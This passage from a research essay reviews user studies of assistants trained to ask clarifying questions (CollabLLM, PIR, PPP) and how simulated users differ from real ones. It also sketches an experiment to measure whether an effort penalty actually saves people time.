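CollabLLM's saving in time was about half its saving in tokens. The proactive prompt reduced tokens in simulation, but people took longer with it, which Wu and colleagues attribute to unnecessary questions. A developer who relied on the simulated token count would have ranked the two baselines in the wrong order.

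These differences could be noise, however. With about 67 people per assistant, if the standard deviation of their times was ten minutes, the standard error of a difference between two assistants is about 104 seconds. The saving of 129 seconds is only slightly larger than that.

The design also limited how people could save time. Everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, so an assistant could not save time by finishing in three. The workers earned a flat $10 per conversation, which gave them a reason to hurry but also to stay until the end. Their times included waiting for replies, so shorter replies may have reduced waiting as well as reading time.

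### PIR's eight participants

Chen and colleagues trained a model, PIR, to ask questions while reasoning, and tested it with eight members of their research group. The participants used pairs of unnamed models on grade-school math problems with a missing premise and gave about 500 judgments of which model they preferred.

| | PIR preferred | Other model preferred | PIR: correct | Other model: correct | PIR: turns | Other model: turns |
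|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a reasoning model | 52% | 20% | 59% | 31% | 1.22 | 2.63 |
| Against a standard model | 35% | 22% | 58% | 47% | 1.26 | 2.06 |

The remaining judgments were ties. PIR also used 69% fewer tokens than the reasoning model and 46% fewer than the standard one.

The participants clearly liked PIR, but they may have liked it for its accuracy rather than its savings in turns and tokens. Its leads in preference and accuracy were both smaller against the standard model, but so were its savings, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

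Five hundred judgments from eight colleagues are also much weaker evidence than judgments from 500 different people. Because every problem was missing information, the study couldn't measure how much a clarifying question annoys someone whose request was already clear.

### PPP's programmers

Sun and colleagues recruited 33 people with programming experience to fix software issues with a coding agent. The 300 sessions covered 100 tasks and three agents: GPT-5, the original 36-billion-parameter model, and the same model after PPP training, which penalizes questions that are hard to answer.

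The trained model's overall rating was 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. It solved 71% of issues and the original model solved 70%, so its higher rating probably came from the interaction. The trained model asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other two, and participants considered the number of questions about right in 79% of its sessions.

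Questions that required research stayed rare in training, but with real programmers the trained agent asked more high-effort questions than the other agents, as well as more low-effort ones. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a gap between simulated and real effort. Some of the increase would be expected from any agent that asks so often, but participants also complained that questions were generic or excessive and that the agent went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail.

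The setting probably made answering easier than it would be at work. Participants could see the full bug report and the correct fix, so they had most of the answers in front of them and little reason to doubt the result.

### None of the studies isolates the penalty

All three studies compare a trained assistant with models that received none of that training. The training also rewarded success and, depending on the method, engagement, helpful questions or following the user's preferences. Any of these could have saved people time or made them happier. Wu and colleagues tested different rewards only in simulation, and CToM's comparison with and without its effort penalty also used a simulated user.

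PPP came closest to a direct test. Sun and colleagues had already trained a version without the effort reward, but they left it out of the study with programmers. They paid $5 per task, so another 100 sessions would have added about $500 in payments.

### How real users differ from simulated ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 airline and shop tasks, with the same agent. The table compares the people's messages with those of GPT-4o, one of the 31 models.

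| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulators tended to give more details at once than people did, and to redirect the conversation politely where a person might complain that the fees were ridiculous. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, and in 77.8% of conversations with the easiest one.

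An easy simulator can also give a length penalty more influence in training, because the penalty alone ranks the conversations in a GRPO group when they all succeed. With four attempts per group, that happens in about 16% of groups if each attempt succeeds 63.6% of the time, and in about 37% at 77.8%. (This assumes that all tasks are equally hard and the attempts are independent.)

Real customers may write even less than people playing a role. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, compared simulated customers with real ones at Nubank, where an agent handles questions about bank cards. Real customers wrote a median of 19 words and sent a median of 3 messages, while simulated customers wrote 111 words and sent 6 messages. At the composing speed used earlier, 19 words take one minute and 111 take almost six. In about a quarter of the real conversations, the customer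 sent only one message.

Dividing these medians gives roughly 6 words per real message and 18 per simulated one. An assistant that prevents one correction would appear to save about three times as much typing in simulation as it does in reality. But a customer who writes six words also leaves more unsaid, so a good question might prevent more corrections than it would in simulation, which could make the simulated savings too low.

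Not every study finds the gap in length. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports similar numbers of turns and words per turn for people and simulated users. The simulated users were polite in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. Perhaps people who act out an assigned task write more than customers waiting for their own bank card.

Grading can favour the simulator's style too. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, a language-model judge scored simulated users at 0.851 and reference conversations at 0.772. The simulated users were more cooperative and wordier, and the rubric rewarded sustained follow-up. The scores were nearly equal on clarity and awareness of context, which depend less on length.

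Better prompting may not fix this. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people and tested it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours became more human-like, but the simulator's overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

Imperfect simulators can still help developers choose between agents. Alcobaça and colleagues used over 16,000 simulated conversations to screen 29 configurations of Nubank's agent. In a live test, the configuration they selected raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. This result is good evidence that simulation can find a more capable agent, but the test didn't measure how long customers spent reading and typing.

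### When the simulator changes

Chen and colleagues trained PIR with two user simulators. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B with the stronger GPT-4o-mini raised math accuracy from 32.7% to 34.0%, which is within the noise for 1,000 problems. Turns rose from 1.80 to 2.27, and tokens from 1,700 to 1,850.

The change in turns is larger than the effect of the reward terms meant to control turns, since removing those terms raised turns only to 2.04. A developer who changed both the simulator and the reward could therefore easily credit a saving to the wrong change.

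A stronger simulator can also supply knowledge that a real user wouldn't have. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, PIR's accuracy was 25.6% with the weaker simulator and 45.5% with the stronger one. Much of that gain may have come from the simulated user's answers. Someone who asks an assistant a trivia question usually doesn't know the answer, so the assistant would waste their time by asking them for help.

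PPP's effort scores also changed by almost 15 points when the same trained agent interacted with other simulators. An assistant that does well with several simulators is less likely to have merely adapted to one of them, but it still needs to be tested with people, because the simulators may all be unrealistically patient.

### An experiment that would isolate the penalty

A direct test would train the same model with and without the penalty, keeping the tasks, simulator and task reward the same. Repeating each version's training at least three times would show how much the results vary by chance. People would then use both versions, in random order and without knowing which was which, for comparable tasks they need done. They should be free to leave without losing pay.

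The software would record typing time, including deletions, separately from time spent waiting. The time between a reply appearing and the user's next keystroke includes both reading and thinking, so eye tracking for some participants would help separate the two. Time spent in other windows would show how much work the user did checking answers or looking things up. Abandoned conversations would stay in the results, labeled as such, so that giving up wouldn't count as a saving.

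The sample would have to be larger than CollabLLM's. If the standard deviation of people's times is half the average, a study needs about 390 people per assistant to detect a 10% saving four times out of five. If each person tries both assistants and their two times have a correlation of 0.5, about 200 people in total are enough.

Researchers would also need to check outcomes later. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures. Some of those checks were probably too strict, but some people may not have noticed that the agent had changed the wrong order. A week later, researchers could ask whether the code still worked or the booking was right, count how many people had to return to the same problem, and have experts grade the results without knowing which assistant produced them.

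Even this study would miss most rare harms. If a missing warning hurts one user in 200, a study of 200 people would include only one such case on average. Some tasks should contain a planted hazard, such as a reset that erases a password on a test device, so researchers can see who gets the warning and acts on it.

Testing every penalty weight this way would be expensive. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Developers could likewise compare penalty weights in simulation, then test zero and the two or three most promising values with people. A company with enough customers could run the final comparison as a live test, as Nubank did when it changed its agent's model.
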